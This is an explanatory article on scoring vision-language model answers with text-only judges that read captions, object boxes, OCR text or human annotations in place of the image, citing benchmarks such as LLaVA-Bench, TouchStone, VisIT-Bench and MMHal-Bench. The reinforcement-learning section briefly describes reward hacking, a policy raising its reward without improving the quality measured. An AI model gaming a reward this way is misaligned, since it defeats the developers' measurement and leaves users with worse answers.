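# Scoring answers about images with text-only reward models and judges that read a description of the image

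## Why a judge that cannot see images is asked to grade answers about them

A vision-language model takes images or video frames along with text and replies in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read signs and answer questions about charts or film clips. To improve one, developers must tell its good answers from its bad ones many thousands of times. Human graders are slow and expensive, so a second model, the judge, does much of the grading. Some judges receive the image, but others read only text. Before a text-only judge can start, a person or another model has to put the image into words, such as a caption, a list of objects, the writing on a sign or an annotator's notes. Any text that stands in for the image is a description, and the person or model that produces it is the describer.

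A photo of a market stall shows four crates of apples, a handwritten sign that reads "2.50" and a dog asleep under the table. A user asks, "How much are the apples?", and the model answers, "They cost 2.50." The judge receives only the caption "A fruit stall at an outdoor market". The answer is right, but the judge cannot confirm this from the caption.

### Vision-language models and their mistakes

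Most vision-language models have an ordinary language model at their core. A simple example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues built from publicly available parts in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). An image encoder called CLIP converts the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a trained matrix maps each vector into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model takes in the resulting sequence of "visual tokens" along with the question and writes its answer one token at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) attributes most of LLaVA's abilities to its training examples and little to this architecture.

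Those examples were scarce. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) reported that LLaVA's training set had 150,000 synthetic conversations about images, while Flan, a collection for text-only models, had more than 100 million examples. They linked the shortage to hallucination, which means making claims (single checkable statements about the image) that the image does not support. For example, when they showed LLaVA a photo of a motorcycle with no rider and asked for the rider's gender, it answered that the rider was a woman.

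Hallucinations can be much smaller than that. Suppose the model says that the apples cost "2.50 euros a kilo". The sign shows the number but no currency or unit, so two of the three claims have no basis in the photo. Most readers would still accept the answer.

### Reward models, prompted judges and the uses of a score

A judge can be a reward model, which is a model trained on preferences to give an answer a number, where higher means better. The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one question, with a mark on the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design, a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state after the last token into a single score. Write r⁺ for the score of the preferred answer and r⁻ for the score of the other. The model treats the probability that a person prefers the first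 answer as σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the pairwise loss:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

If the two scores are equal, the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when that answer trails by 2 points, so training changes the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

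The alternative is a prompted judge, which is a general language model that reads grading instructions, the question and one or more answers, then writes a verdict or a grade. It is quick to set up because it needs no preference data of its own, but Lambert notes that prompted judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests built for reward models.

Developers use the resulting scores in three main ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the vision-language model under training (the policy) writes answers, the judge scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) did much to establish this method for text. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.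 Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from its starting point. Without one, the policy may learn to raise its reward without improving the quality the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes the judge out of the training loop. The developers sample several answers to each question beforehand, have the judge score them, and keep a better and a worse one as a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the policy on such pairs with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning:

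L = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave it before training, and β controls how closely the policy stays to that earlier model. This is the same pairwise loss, except that an answer's score is now how much training has raised its probability.

Best-of-N does not train the policy. The model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested judges this way with N = 8 in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*. An inaccurate score in best-of-N affects only one reply, whereas in reinforcement learning or DPO it influences the policy's weights and can affect replies to other questions.

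### The pipeline in symbols

Let x be the image, q the question and y the answer. The describer produces a description d = D(x, q), and the text-only judge computes

r = R(q, d, y).

A judge that sees the image computes r = R(x, q, y) instead.

Many describers never use the question, q. A caption from a photo archive, for example, was written before anyone asked a question, so it is the same for every question. If the describer reads the question first, the result is a question-conditioned description. Li, Lin and colleagues built a judge that uses such descriptions and called it "Cascade". A vision-language model reads the question and describes the image, and a text reward model then scores the answer using that description.

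The judge has access to the image only through its description, d. If two images x₁ and x₂ yield the same description, the judge must give any answer the same score for both, because it receives the same input.

A second stall might differ from the first only in its sign, which reads "3.50". The caption "A fruit stall at an outdoor market" fits both photos equally well. If the judge has to choose between "They cost 2.50" and "They cost 3.50", it will be wrong about one of the stalls whichever answer it scores higher, and if it scores them equally it gives no guidance. A more capable language model would have the same problem, because the caption doesn't include the price. It could still produce a score, but only from what the text does contain, such as the fluency of the answer or how plausible the price sounds for apples.

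A better description would help. A describer given the question might write "A fruit stall; a handwritten sign by the apples reads 2.50", and the judge could then simply compare two pieces of text. A reference answer (an answer taken as correct and shown to the judge) would also work for this question, provided that its writer had looked at the sign.

### Pure and mixed forms

In the pure form of the pipeline, the judge receives no image. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, with ChatGPT scoring answers about videos from a detailed caption and a reference answer, without any frames. In the mixed form, the judge receives both the image and the description, and computes R(x, q, d, y). Sun and colleagues' factually augmented RLHF uses the mixed form, with a reward model that takes the image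 along with human-written captions or other annotations.

Evidence about one form does not carry over to the other, although results for the two are often reported together as caption-based rewards. Given the poor caption of the market stall, a mixed judge that processes images reasonably well can still get the price from the sign, while a pure judge has only the caption. The mixed form also needs a judge that can process images, so it does not help anyone who used a description because they had no such judge. Its purpose is to make a judge that already processes images more accurate. Sun and colleagues added the captions because their reward model, built from the same kind of model as the policy, sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations.

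### Why people built it

In early 2023, the most obvious reason was a lack of access to strong models that accepted images. Liu and colleagues wanted ChatGPT and GPT-4, the strongest language models of the day, to write training conversations about images, but both accepted only text. They therefore gave the models captions and a list of bounding boxes, each naming an object and giving its location as four coordinates. From these, the models produced 158,000 training examples. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) gives the same reason for this approach, that no strong model that could take images was publicly available to act as a teacher. Both works concern writing training data, not grading, but a developer who wanted GPT-4 as a judge had the same problem and could also give it text descriptions of the images.

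Another reason was that researchers had been collecting human preferences on text for years, and Li, Lin and colleagues list many high-quality text datasets. Anyone could reuse a reward model trained on such data if the image could be described in words. Collecting new preferences about images meant paying annotators. Sun and colleagues spent $3,000 on 10,000 human preferences, or 30 cents each, which is modest for a research project, but the total grows with every new domain and every new version of the policy. The vision-language models that could have served as judges had also been trained on limited data, so a language model with a good caption might well grade better than a model that had the image but interpreted it poorly.

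Price was another reason, especially for video, where one question may require a judge to process many frames. Zhang and colleagues put the total cost of their caption-based scoring at under $20, at $1.50 per million tokens, compared with $30 per million tokens for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. At the lower rate, $20 buys about 13 million tokens, or about 110 for each of the 120,000 answers the project scored, which is very little for a prompt containing a detailed caption, a question and two answers. The total also excludes the cost of the captions, which GPT-4V had written from ten frames per video. The twentyfold gap in price per token is more reliable, but it compares two different models and so reflects more than the difference between text and images.

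How much compute a text-only judge saves depends on how often each description is reused. Suppose a description takes C units of compute to produce, and scoring one answer takes t from text and v from the image. Scoring N answers to the same question then takes C + N·t with a text-only judge and N·v with a judge that sees the image. With a single answer there may be no saving, because the describer has to process the image anyway. With six answers per question, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the compute for the description is spread over six scores, and a general caption can also be reused for other questions about the same video. A description conditioned on one question loses that second kind of reuse. The saving is largest when a dataset already comes with human captions, because C is then close to zero.

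### Which reasons still hold in 2026

The access problem was short-lived. By November 2023, *To See is to Believe* (2023) was already giving GPT-4V images and using it to write training data about them. The paper criticised data made from text descriptions for limiting how much visual detail a model could learn to perceive. Developers can now also choose among open reward models that take images. *Learning What Matters* (2026) compares several on VL-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers about an image. Skywork-VL-Reward, with 7 billion parameters, chose correctly 73% of the time. MM-RLHF-Reward, another open model of the same size, scored 50%, the same as chance. Some judges that take images are therefore useful, but image input alone does not make a model a good judge.

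The argument that image preference data is scarce still partly holds. Several preference datasets for images had appeared by 2025, but *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still describes annotated pairs as expensive to collect and sometimes inconsistent with each other. Li, Fan and colleagues built a judge that still receives the image but needs no human preference labels. They trained one small layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to score a web caption above an altered version of the same caption. (A further round of training made the judge better at reducing hallucinated captions but lowered its scores on every reward benchmark, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on figures like the 73% above.) Li, Lin and colleagues made use of existing text preferences instead. Many vision-language models are built on the same base language model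 as a text reward model, so they could combine the weights of the two to get a judge that can process images without further training. A shortage of image preferences is therefore still a problem, but developers no longer have to withhold the image from the judge because of it.

Cost is the strongest remaining reason to use a judge that cannot see images. Scoring from text can still be cheaper, especially for long videos, if a good description already exists or one description will serve for many answers. That saving does not depend on the prices quoted by Zhang and colleagues, which date from 2024 and are a poor guide to what either kind of judge costs now. The comparison with GPT-4V is weaker still because developers can run a 7-billion-parameter judge on their own machines. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the questions. The market-stall caption is enough for scoring answers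 to "What kind of place is this?", but a score based on it is useless for "How much are the apples?"

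## What the image is turned into: captions, object lists, recognised text and human annotations

Whether a judge can settle a question about the market stall depends on who described the photo and why. The table gives an invented example of each common kind of description. Another person or model could include more or less.

| Description and its maker | Example for the market stall | Price | Four crates | Dog |
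|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short captions by five people | "A fruit stall at an outdoor market"; "Apples for sale in crates"; "A dog sleeps under a fruit stand" … | no | no | if one writer mentions it |
| Object categories and boxes, by annotators or a detector | apple: [0.21, 0.40, 0.27, 0.46] … dog: [0.35, 0.78, 0.58, 0.93] | no | no | yes |
| Captions of image regions, by annotators | "crate of red apples"; "a wooden crate"; "white sign"; "dog lying down" … | rarely | unreliable | yes |
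| Recognised text, by software | "2.50" | number only | no | no |
| Rationale for the answer to "Is the stall open?" | "The crates are full and a price is on display." | no | no | no |
| Long caption by a model | "Several crates of apples stand beside a small handwritten sign. A dog sleeps under the table." | no | no | yes |
| Question-conditioned description for "How much are the apples?" | "A handwritten sign by the apples reads 2.50." | yes | no | no |
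| Detailed human annotation | "Four crates of apples; a sign reading 2.50, with no currency or unit; a dog asleep under the table …" | yes | yes | yes |

### Short captions and object boxes

COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photos, is a common source of ready-made descriptions. It has about five human-written captions per image. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) reports 591,753 captions for the 118,287 training images. Five writers notice more than one does, but they mostly describe the same main subject. In the LLaVA paper, Liu, Li and colleagues print the captions for a photo of people loading a car in a garage. All five mention the vehicle. Two call it an SUV, one calls it a van, and none gives the number of people. A judge with only these captions couldn't check the number of people in an answer, and it would find some support for both "SUV" and "van".

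A judge can use COCO's object boxes to count the boxes labelled "person" or work out which of two objects is further left. But the boxes only cover categories on COCO's fixed list, which includes apples and dogs but not crates. They also leave out colours, actions and writing.

The original LLaVA judge, GPT-4 without image input, read both captions and bounding boxes. In the first of two tests, LLaVA-Bench (COCO), Liu, Li and colleagues asked LLaVA 90 questions about 30 photos. The judge received the question, the captions and boxes, LLaVA's answer, and a reference answer that GPT-4 had written from the same text. It rated each answer from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explained its ratings. LLaVA's overall score was 85.1% of the reference score.

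The researchers had also generated the questions from captions and boxes, so the questions were unlikely to cover anything missing from them. They called the reference answers an approximate upper bound on performance. This bound holds only for questions that can be answered from the text, because a model that sees the photo may correctly mention things that are not in any caption.

The main text of the LLaVA paper reports that GPT-4 gave nearly the same result when it scored the same answers three times, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the second test, but it does not compare the judge with human graders. *ViP-LLaVA* (2023) similarly found a variance of 0.1 over five runs of a text-only GPT-4 judge. These checks show that the scores are repeatable, but a judge can still make the same mistake every time if the description omits a detail such as the price. *LLaVA-Grounding* (2023)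 expanded the test to 1,000 COCO images and kept a similar chat score.

### Captions for regions of the image

Visual Genome, another public collection, has captions for separate regions of each image. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that an image typically has 21 such regions, each with a short phrase, a position and a size. The phrases can include clothing, colours and actions, which object categories omit.

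The captions also overlap and sometimes conflict. In a photo of elephants near a river, two almost identical boxes are captioned "group of green chairs" and "blue chairs on a deck", so the text supports either colour. One woman is described as both "woman wearing long dress" and "a woman wearing a yellow dress", and a judge that counted phrases would count her twice. When the researchers used these captions to generate training questions, they warned GPT-4 that boxes that overlap heavily might refer to the same object. They also deleted questions about facial expressions, because Visual Genome's captions don't record them.

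GAVIE used GPT-4 as the judge and gave it the region captions and box coordinates, the instruction and the model's response. GPT-4 scored the response from 0 to 10 for accuracy and separately from 0 to 10 for relevance. It did this without a reference answer for Visual Genome images, but compared the response with one for other images and for questions that tested knowledge.

Three language-processing experts checked GAVIE by rating responses to 40 instructions while looking at the images. They agreed with GAVIE on the best two of six models and on the worst, but not always on the order of the other three. The paper doesn't report how often the experts and GAVIE agreed on individual answers.

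The paper's evidence on repeatability is hard to interpret. Over five runs, the standard deviation of a model's scores was as high as 2.46 points, but the researchers state that an answer's scores always stayed within one grade, such as 6 to 8. Five scores between 6 and 8 cannot have a standard deviation above about 1.1, so either some scores crossed the grade boundaries or the reported figure includes differences between questions.

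### Recognised text

Captions and boxes often omit the writing in an image, which optical character recognition (OCR) software can extract. In *LLaVAR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran two publicly available OCR tools on each image so that one could make up for the other's errors. On the cover of a children's book, one tool read "Lets Go Under the Seal" and the other "Let's Go Under the Sea!" The researchers also painted over the writing and had BLIP-2, a captioning model, describe the rest of the picture. GPT-4 turned the OCR text and captions into 16,000 training conversations for about $300.

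OCR output can establish the wording of a sign, but without positions it may not show what the sign refers to. If the stall also sold pears, the judge could not tell from the text "2.50 3.20" which price was for the apples.

Image resolution also affects which text OCR captures. For a larger set of training examples, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues shrank the images before running OCR so that the model would not have to learn text too small for its image encoder. Doing the same in a judge's pipeline would be a mistake, because a policy with a higher-resolution encoder could read small print missing from the OCR output, and its correct answer would look unsupported.

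The LLaVAR evaluation includes 50 images containing text, with questions based on OCR output and human-written captions. GPT-4 scored each model's answers relative to its own answers. LLaVAR scored 91.7%, and LLaVA scored 87.9% at the same image resolution. The evaluation followed LLaVA's method, so the judge presumably read the OCR output and captions, but the main text does not list the judge's exact inputs or report whether its scores agreed with human judgments.

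### Rationales and long model-written captions

Some datasets include a rationale, in which an annotator explains why the correct answer is correct. ScienceQA, for example, has 21,000 multiple-choice science questions whose answers come with lectures and explanations. A rationale can contain background knowledge that a caption would not include, which helps with questions that require reasoning. However, it covers only what supports the answer, so the stall rationale in the table explains why the stall is open but does not mention the dog. Existing rationales are easy to reuse, but writing new ones requires knowledgeable annotators.

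On ScienceQA, a text-only judge improved accuracy on image questions without a description of the image, so success on such questions can overstate how good a description is. Liu, Li and colleagues asked text-only GPT-4 to choose a final answer whenever its own answer differed from LLaVA's. GPT-4 received only the question and both answers. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.5% overall, and from 88.0% to 89.0% on questions with an image. The researchers explain that some of those questions don't require the image.

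A vision-language model can write a long caption for any image with one call, even if nobody has annotated the image. Zhang, Gui and colleagues used such captions from GPT-4V for their video judge. Long captions usually cover the main objects and their arrangement, but the captioning model determines which details are included and can hallucinate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues included a warning about this in their GPT-4 prompt, even though their BLIP-2 captions were short.

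An experiment by Liu, Lin and colleagues gives some idea of what is lost when a model replaces human annotators. They trained a vision-language model on questions and answers that GPT-4 had written from region captions. Before this training, the model scored 41% on GQA, a test of questions about images. It scored 64% after training with human captions and 60% with captions from an automatic region captioner, so the machine captions provided most of the benefit. Caption errors probably affect a judge more, because a false phrase can lead directly to a wrong score, whereas a model in training learns from many examples at once.

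### Detailed human annotation

A person writing text to replace an image can record far more than a caption does. For their second test, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), Liu, Li and colleagues wrote highly detailed descriptions of 24 images and asked 60 questions about them. The judge received these descriptions instead of captions and boxes. The description of an open fridge lists the contents of each compartment, gives the brand of two yogurts and marks the brand and flavour of a third as unknown.

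That last detail affects a question that asks whether the fridge contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA answered yes, and the researchers counted this as a failure to distinguish yogurt and strawberries from strawberry yogurt. Because the annotators noted what they could not identify, a judge reading the description has reason to distrust a confident answer either way. The judge could mark "yes" as unsupported, but it couldn't confirm that "no" was correct, because the third yogurt might be strawberry.

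For *TouchStone* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), annotators wrote and checked detailed image descriptions for 908 questions, which ranged from reading charts to writing poems about a picture. The judge, GPT-4, received the description, the question, the model's answer and a reference answer that GPT-4 had written from the description. It scored both answers for usefulness, relevance and accuracy, then scored them again with their order reversed, and the researchers averaged the results.

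Unlike the LLaVA and GAVIE papers, *TouchStone* reports a rate of agreement with people. At least three people rated each of 600 answers from three models. The text-only judge, which read a careful description of each image, matched their ratings 72.2% of the time, about six percentage points below the 78.4% agreement among the people themselves. Agreement was lower for the stronger models, and Bai and colleagues concluded that better models would need a more powerful judge. The 72.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the same method would do with the much stronger models of 2026.

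Detailed annotation is expensive because people have to write it for each image. Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) paid their annotators $18 an hour for *VisIT-Bench*. At that rate, a description that took five minutes would cost $1.50, and describing 20,000 images for training would cost $30,000. Describing a few hundred images for a test would cost much less.

### Descriptions written for the question

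Even a long general description leaves something out, and its writer has to guess what a reader will need. A question-conditioned description, written with a specific question in mind, removes much of the guesswork. Bitton and colleagues gave annotators an image and an instruction, and asked for a caption that would let someone follow the instruction without seeing the image. For an instruction about the colours of some sweets, the annotator listed the exact colours. For an instruction to come up with a song title based on the advice printed on a jeep's wheel cover, the annotator quoted the advice in full.

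The researchers tested these captions on 150 instructions, each with a single image. GPT-4 followed the instruction correctly in 91% of cases when it read the human captions, but in only 31% when it read captions from BLIP-2. An ordinary machine caption of the time was therefore inadequate for most of these tasks. The human caption writers were given the question and BLIP-2 was not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 60-point difference came from knowing the question and how much from having a person write the caption.

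A good description was not always enough, either. For instructions involving several images, GPT-4's answers were correct only 63% of the time. Annotators blamed the caption in 6% of cases and GPT-4 itself in 30%. A text-only judge could likewise have all the necessary facts but be unable to combine them reliably.

VisIT-Bench's judge, also GPT-4, received the question-conditioned caption, the instruction and two answers, and chose the better answer. It judged each pair in both orders. A second version also received a reference answer but agreed with people slightly less often, so the researchers kept the simpler one. Five crowdworkers compared each of 690 pairs of model answers to provide a test of the judge. In the 336 pairs where all five agreed, the judge made the same choice 93% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the longer answer. This is good evidence that the judge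 can recognise clear differences, but the 93% covers only the easier half of the sample.

The judge was also harsher than people when it compared a model's answer with a reference written by GPT-4. People preferred LLaVA's answer in 26% of comparisons, and the judge preferred it in 19%. Bitton and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours answers resembling its own. Another possible cause is that GPT-4 wrote the reference from the same caption the judge read. The reference could therefore contain only visual details that the caption supported, while LLaVA could mention true details that the judge could not confirm.

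### How a question can mislead the describer

A describer that is given the question may also repeat a mistake in it. Suppose a user asks, "What colour is the cat under the table?" when the animal is actually a dog. The describer might write "A brown cat is asleep under the table", and the judge would then penalise a policy that correctly pointed out the error and reward one that accepted the false premise.

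Vision-language models are prone to accepting false premises. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, Liu, Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly 92% of the time when the right answer was "yes" and 15% of the time when it was "no". More recent models can make a more extreme version of this error. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions where the correct image had been replaced by a blank or unrelated one. Before any extra training, the models answered as if they had the right evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. These rates show how readily a model can construct an answer from the question alone, but they don't predict how often a describer with the correct photo will accept a false premise, because it has more to work with.

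Ahmed and colleagues reduced the rate to between 3% and 18% by training models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The same training could help a describer reject a false premise, but it also made one model wrongly decline to answer questions about valid images, between 3.5% and 25% of the time across four training runs.

A simpler precaution is to have the describer write a general description before it sees the question and another afterwards, then give the judge both. If the first mentions a dog and the second a cat, the judge at least has evidence of a conflict. The general description also helps because a description written for the question often contains the answer, for example "A handwritten sign by the apples reads 2.50". With such a description, the judge mainly checks whether the policy agrees with the describer, and if the describer misread the sign, the judge will mark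 a correct answer as wrong.

### Where the practice survives

*Prometheus-Vision* (January 2024) presented a 13-billion-parameter judge that takes the image itself as input, partly to avoid relying on a description. Text-only judges are still used when someone has already established the relevant facts, or when a rough description of the image is enough.

When a question has a known answer, a text-only judge can score a reply without a description of the image. *VisionThink* (2025), which trains a vision-language model with reinforcement learning, uses a judge that reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, then returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The paper reports that language models judged more accurately than vision-language models in this role, at lower cost, and that a user study of 1,000 cases found no wrong verdicts. The judge only has to decide whether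 two answers agree, which is much easier than checking every claim in a long reply, but its verdicts depend on the reference answers being right.

Captions are still used as evidence. Ahmed and colleagues measured their models' errors with GPT-5.5, which read the question, a caption of each image the model had actually received, and the response. They call this judge "image-aware", although it receives text in place of the image, and they checked it against 420 human labels. A caption suits this task because it mainly has to show whether the image was blank or unrelated to the question, and can omit details such as the price on a sign.

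The practice has also spread to sound and video. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) uses a judge that compares a model's descriptions with ground-truth captions of the audio and the video. On 200 samples, its scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.82 for audio and 0.73 for video, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The two human raters also worked from the captions, without access to the videos. Their agreement with the judge shows that it compares texts much as people do, but neither the judge nor the raters could have detected errors in the captions.

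## How a text-only judge turns a description and an answer into a score

Once a description replaces the photo of the market stall, the judge only has to compare two texts, the description and the answer. Depending on how developers set it up, the judge may output only a number, write an explanation before giving a rating, choose between two answers, or check an answer claim by claim.

### A number from a trained reward model

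A trained reward model reads all its inputs as one sequence. In Sun and colleagues' layout, the image comes first, followed by a field labelled "Factual Information" that holds the captions, then the user's question and the answer. A text-only version would use the same layout without the image. Because the output is a single number, a developer who sees a low score can't tell whether the answer contradicted a caption or was just badly written.

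The model has to learn to use the captions as evidence, because nothing in this design forces it to. It learns this from preference pairs in which the better answer tends to be the one that fits the captions, so Sun and colleagues included the captions when they trained the reward model as well as when they used it.

A reward model trained on ordinary text chat has had no such practice. Its training data contain users' messages and assistants' replies, with no separate place for an image description, so the simplest approach is to paste the description into the user's message. The message might then read, "A fruit stall; a handwritten sign by the apples reads 2.50. How much are the apples?" The model may score replies as if the user had written all of this. "They cost 2.50" would then only repeat what the user already knew, and a reply with some extra chat about apple prices might score higher.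 A reply that mentions "the photo" might lose points because a text chat has no photo. Users are also sometimes wrong, so the model may not treat a statement in their message as true.

These are predictions from how such models are trained, not measured effects. A developer could test them by changing the price in the description but not the answer. If the score hardly changes, the model is not using the description as evidence.

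### Ratings, choices and claim checks from a prompted judge

With a prompted judge, the developer can state what the description is for. In their prompt for ChatGPT, Zhang, Gui and colleagues label each input and call the caption the "Ground Truth Video Caption". They list relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness as criteria, then ask for a brief explanation followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Because the explanation comes first, it can influence the score.

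The evidence is mixed on whether the explanation helps. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2024), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested a judge of short answers about images without it. On one model's answers to questions with ten reference answers each, the judge's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.68 to 0.59. On questions with one reference answer, it rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.64. The researchers suggest that reasoning step by step is more useful when the references disagree with each other.

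A judge can choose the better of two answers without deciding what separates a 3 from a 4, but its choice doesn't show whether either answer is good. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) includes a prompt for this kind of comparison, written for a judge that sees the image. The prompt tells the judge to prefer the answer with less hallucination and says that answers should leave out details that aren't clearly visible. A text-only judge could use much the same prompt with a description in place of the image. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead has a text-only judge compare one answer with two captions, one for the image and one for a different scene. The judge decides which caption the answer is closer to, or that it matches neither.

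Checking each claim separately shows where an answer went wrong. In *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), the judge receives a list of claims and labels each one as a hallucination or not, with a reason. This judge also sees the image and the output of a text detector, and it must reject a claim about writing in the image if even one letter is wrong. For the answer "Four crates of apples at 3.50", such a check could accept the crates and reject the price, while a single middling score would not show which part was wrong. The drawback is that the answer must first be split into claims, which can go wrong when a claim such as "it is brown" depends on an earlier sentence. In the training method Perception-R1, the judge instead starts from a list of visual facts and checks whether each one appears in the answer.

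### Supported, contradicted or not mentioned

Whatever its output format, a text-only judge has to decide whether the description supports a claim in the answer, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Suppose the description is "Several crates of apples stand beside a small handwritten sign. A dog sleeps under the table." The policy answers, "Four crates of apples are on sale for 2.50, and a cat is asleep under the table." The description supports the claim that the crates contain apples. It contradicts the claim about the cat, assuming only one animal is under the table. It doesn't give the price or the exact number of crates.

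The judge needs a rule for those last two claims. Let s be the number of supported claims, k the number contradicted and u the number not mentioned. A strict judge counts unmentioned claims as wrong, and a lenient judge lets them stand:

strict score = s / (s + k + u)

lenient score = (s + u) / (s + k + u)

Here s = 1, k = 1 and u = 2, so the strict score is 1/4 and the lenient score is 3/4. The photo shows that three of the four claims are true, so the lenient judge is right. If the policy had written "six crates" and "3.50" instead, only one claim would be true and the strict judge would be right, but both scores would stay the same because the description lacks the facts needed to distinguish the two answers. The judge could also ignore unmentioned claims and compute s / (s + k), which gives 1/2 for both answers. But then an answer with one supported claim and ten invented ones could get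 a perfect score if the description didn't mention any of the invented ones.

Published prompts use both rules. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) instructs its judge to mark anything "not clearly supported" as a hallucination. That judge is given the image, so the rule mostly affects claims about things that are missing from the image or hard to make out. With a text-only judge, the same wording would also penalise every true detail that the description omits. The text-only GPT-4 judge in *HallusionBench* (2023) follows the lenient rule and counts an answer as correct if it does not conflict with the reference answer. This makes little difference on HallusionBench, where the expected answers are "yes" or "no", but in a long reply the rule would accept every claim that the reference does not contradict.

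Many prompts state neither rule. The one from Zhang and colleagues requires an accurate answer "without introducing factual inaccuracies", but does not specify whether a detail missing from the caption counts as an inaccuracy. One likely reason is that developers reuse criteria between judges that see the image and judges that don't. Zhang and colleagues gave almost the same criteria to a GPT-4V judge that received video frames, and its prompt still refers to a caption and a reference answer that it wasn't given. The accuracy criterion is clear enough for a judge with the video, but a judge with only a caption still has to make the hardest decision, how to score details the caption omits, without guidance.

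Another reason may be that neither rule suits every claim. If annotators marked every dog in a collection of photos, an object list without a dog is good evidence that the photo doesn't show one. But a short caption that doesn't mention a price is no evidence about the price. A more careful prompt could therefore tell the judge to apply the strict rule to the kinds of claim that the description covers completely and the lenient rule to the rest.

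### What a reference answer adds

A reference answer is usually enough to check the most important claim, the one the user asked about. LAVE, the judge that Mañas and colleagues built, relies on this to score answers in visual question answering (VQA), where a reply is often only a word or two. The standard measure at the time, VQA Accuracy, required an exact match with answers written by people. A model asked whose flag was in the picture scored zero for replying "american" if those answers were "usa" and "united states of america".

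LAVE gives a language model the question, the reference answers and the answer to be scored, but no image or description. Because annotators sometimes make mistakes, LAVE first discards any reference answer less than a quarter as common as the most frequent one. The prompt contains eight worked examples, with a separate set of eight for yes-or-no questions. The model writes a rationale and then a rating, r, which is 1 for an incorrect answer, 2 for an ambiguous or incomplete one and 3 for a correct one. The score is (r − 1)/2, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

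To test LAVE, the researchers collected human judgments of about 22,100 answers. Five people looked at the image and marked each answer as correct or incorrect. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, LAVE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human scores, compared with 0.60 for VQA Accuracy. The improvement was larger when questions had only one reference answer. On one such set, LAVE reached 0.60 and VQA Accuracy 0.41. With two open language models, LAVE's overall correlations were 0.65 and 0.64, hardly better than the 0.64 of a simple measure that gives partial credit for similar spelling.

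LAVE also accepted some wrong answers that exact matching would have rejected. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" For models that gave more wrong answers, VQA Accuracy sometimes matched human judgments slightly better than LAVE did.

Mañas and colleagues also tried adding human-written captions to the prompt. With the open model Flan-T5 as the judge, this raised the correlation only from 0.667 to 0.669, and they left captions out of the final version, though captions helped a little on questions with a single reference answer. For short answers, a description adds little once there are good references, but a reference such as "2.50" can't help the judge check other claims in the answer, such as a remark about a dog.

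*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the main answer and any extra claims separately. Its text-only judge, GPT-4o, first decides whether the main answer means the same as the reference, then counts any extra claims that contradict the content of the image. A response counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. Including extra claims changed the ranking of some models. GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer slightly less often than GPT-4o (32.1% compared with 33.0%), but more of its responses contained an error somewhere (42.2% compared with 37.0%).

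### MMHal-Bench and its critics

Sun and colleagues released MMHal-Bench in 2023 to measure hallucination in longer, more realistic answers. They chose 96 questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated, one for each combination of eight question types and 12 object topics. Without seeing the image, GPT-4 read a list of object categories in it, the question, a human-written answer and the model's answer. It then wrote a short explanation and rated the model's answer from 0 to 6, with ratings below 3 meaning that the answer contained a hallucination.

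GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer from LLaVA or IDEFICS, another vision-language model, contained a hallucination. The high rate of hallucinations makes this agreement less impressive. GPT-4 found them in 84% of LLaVA's answers and 61% of IDEFICS's, so a judge that flagged every answer would have agreed with people roughly 70% of the time. The 94% also doesn't measure how well GPT-4 could tell which of two answers was better.

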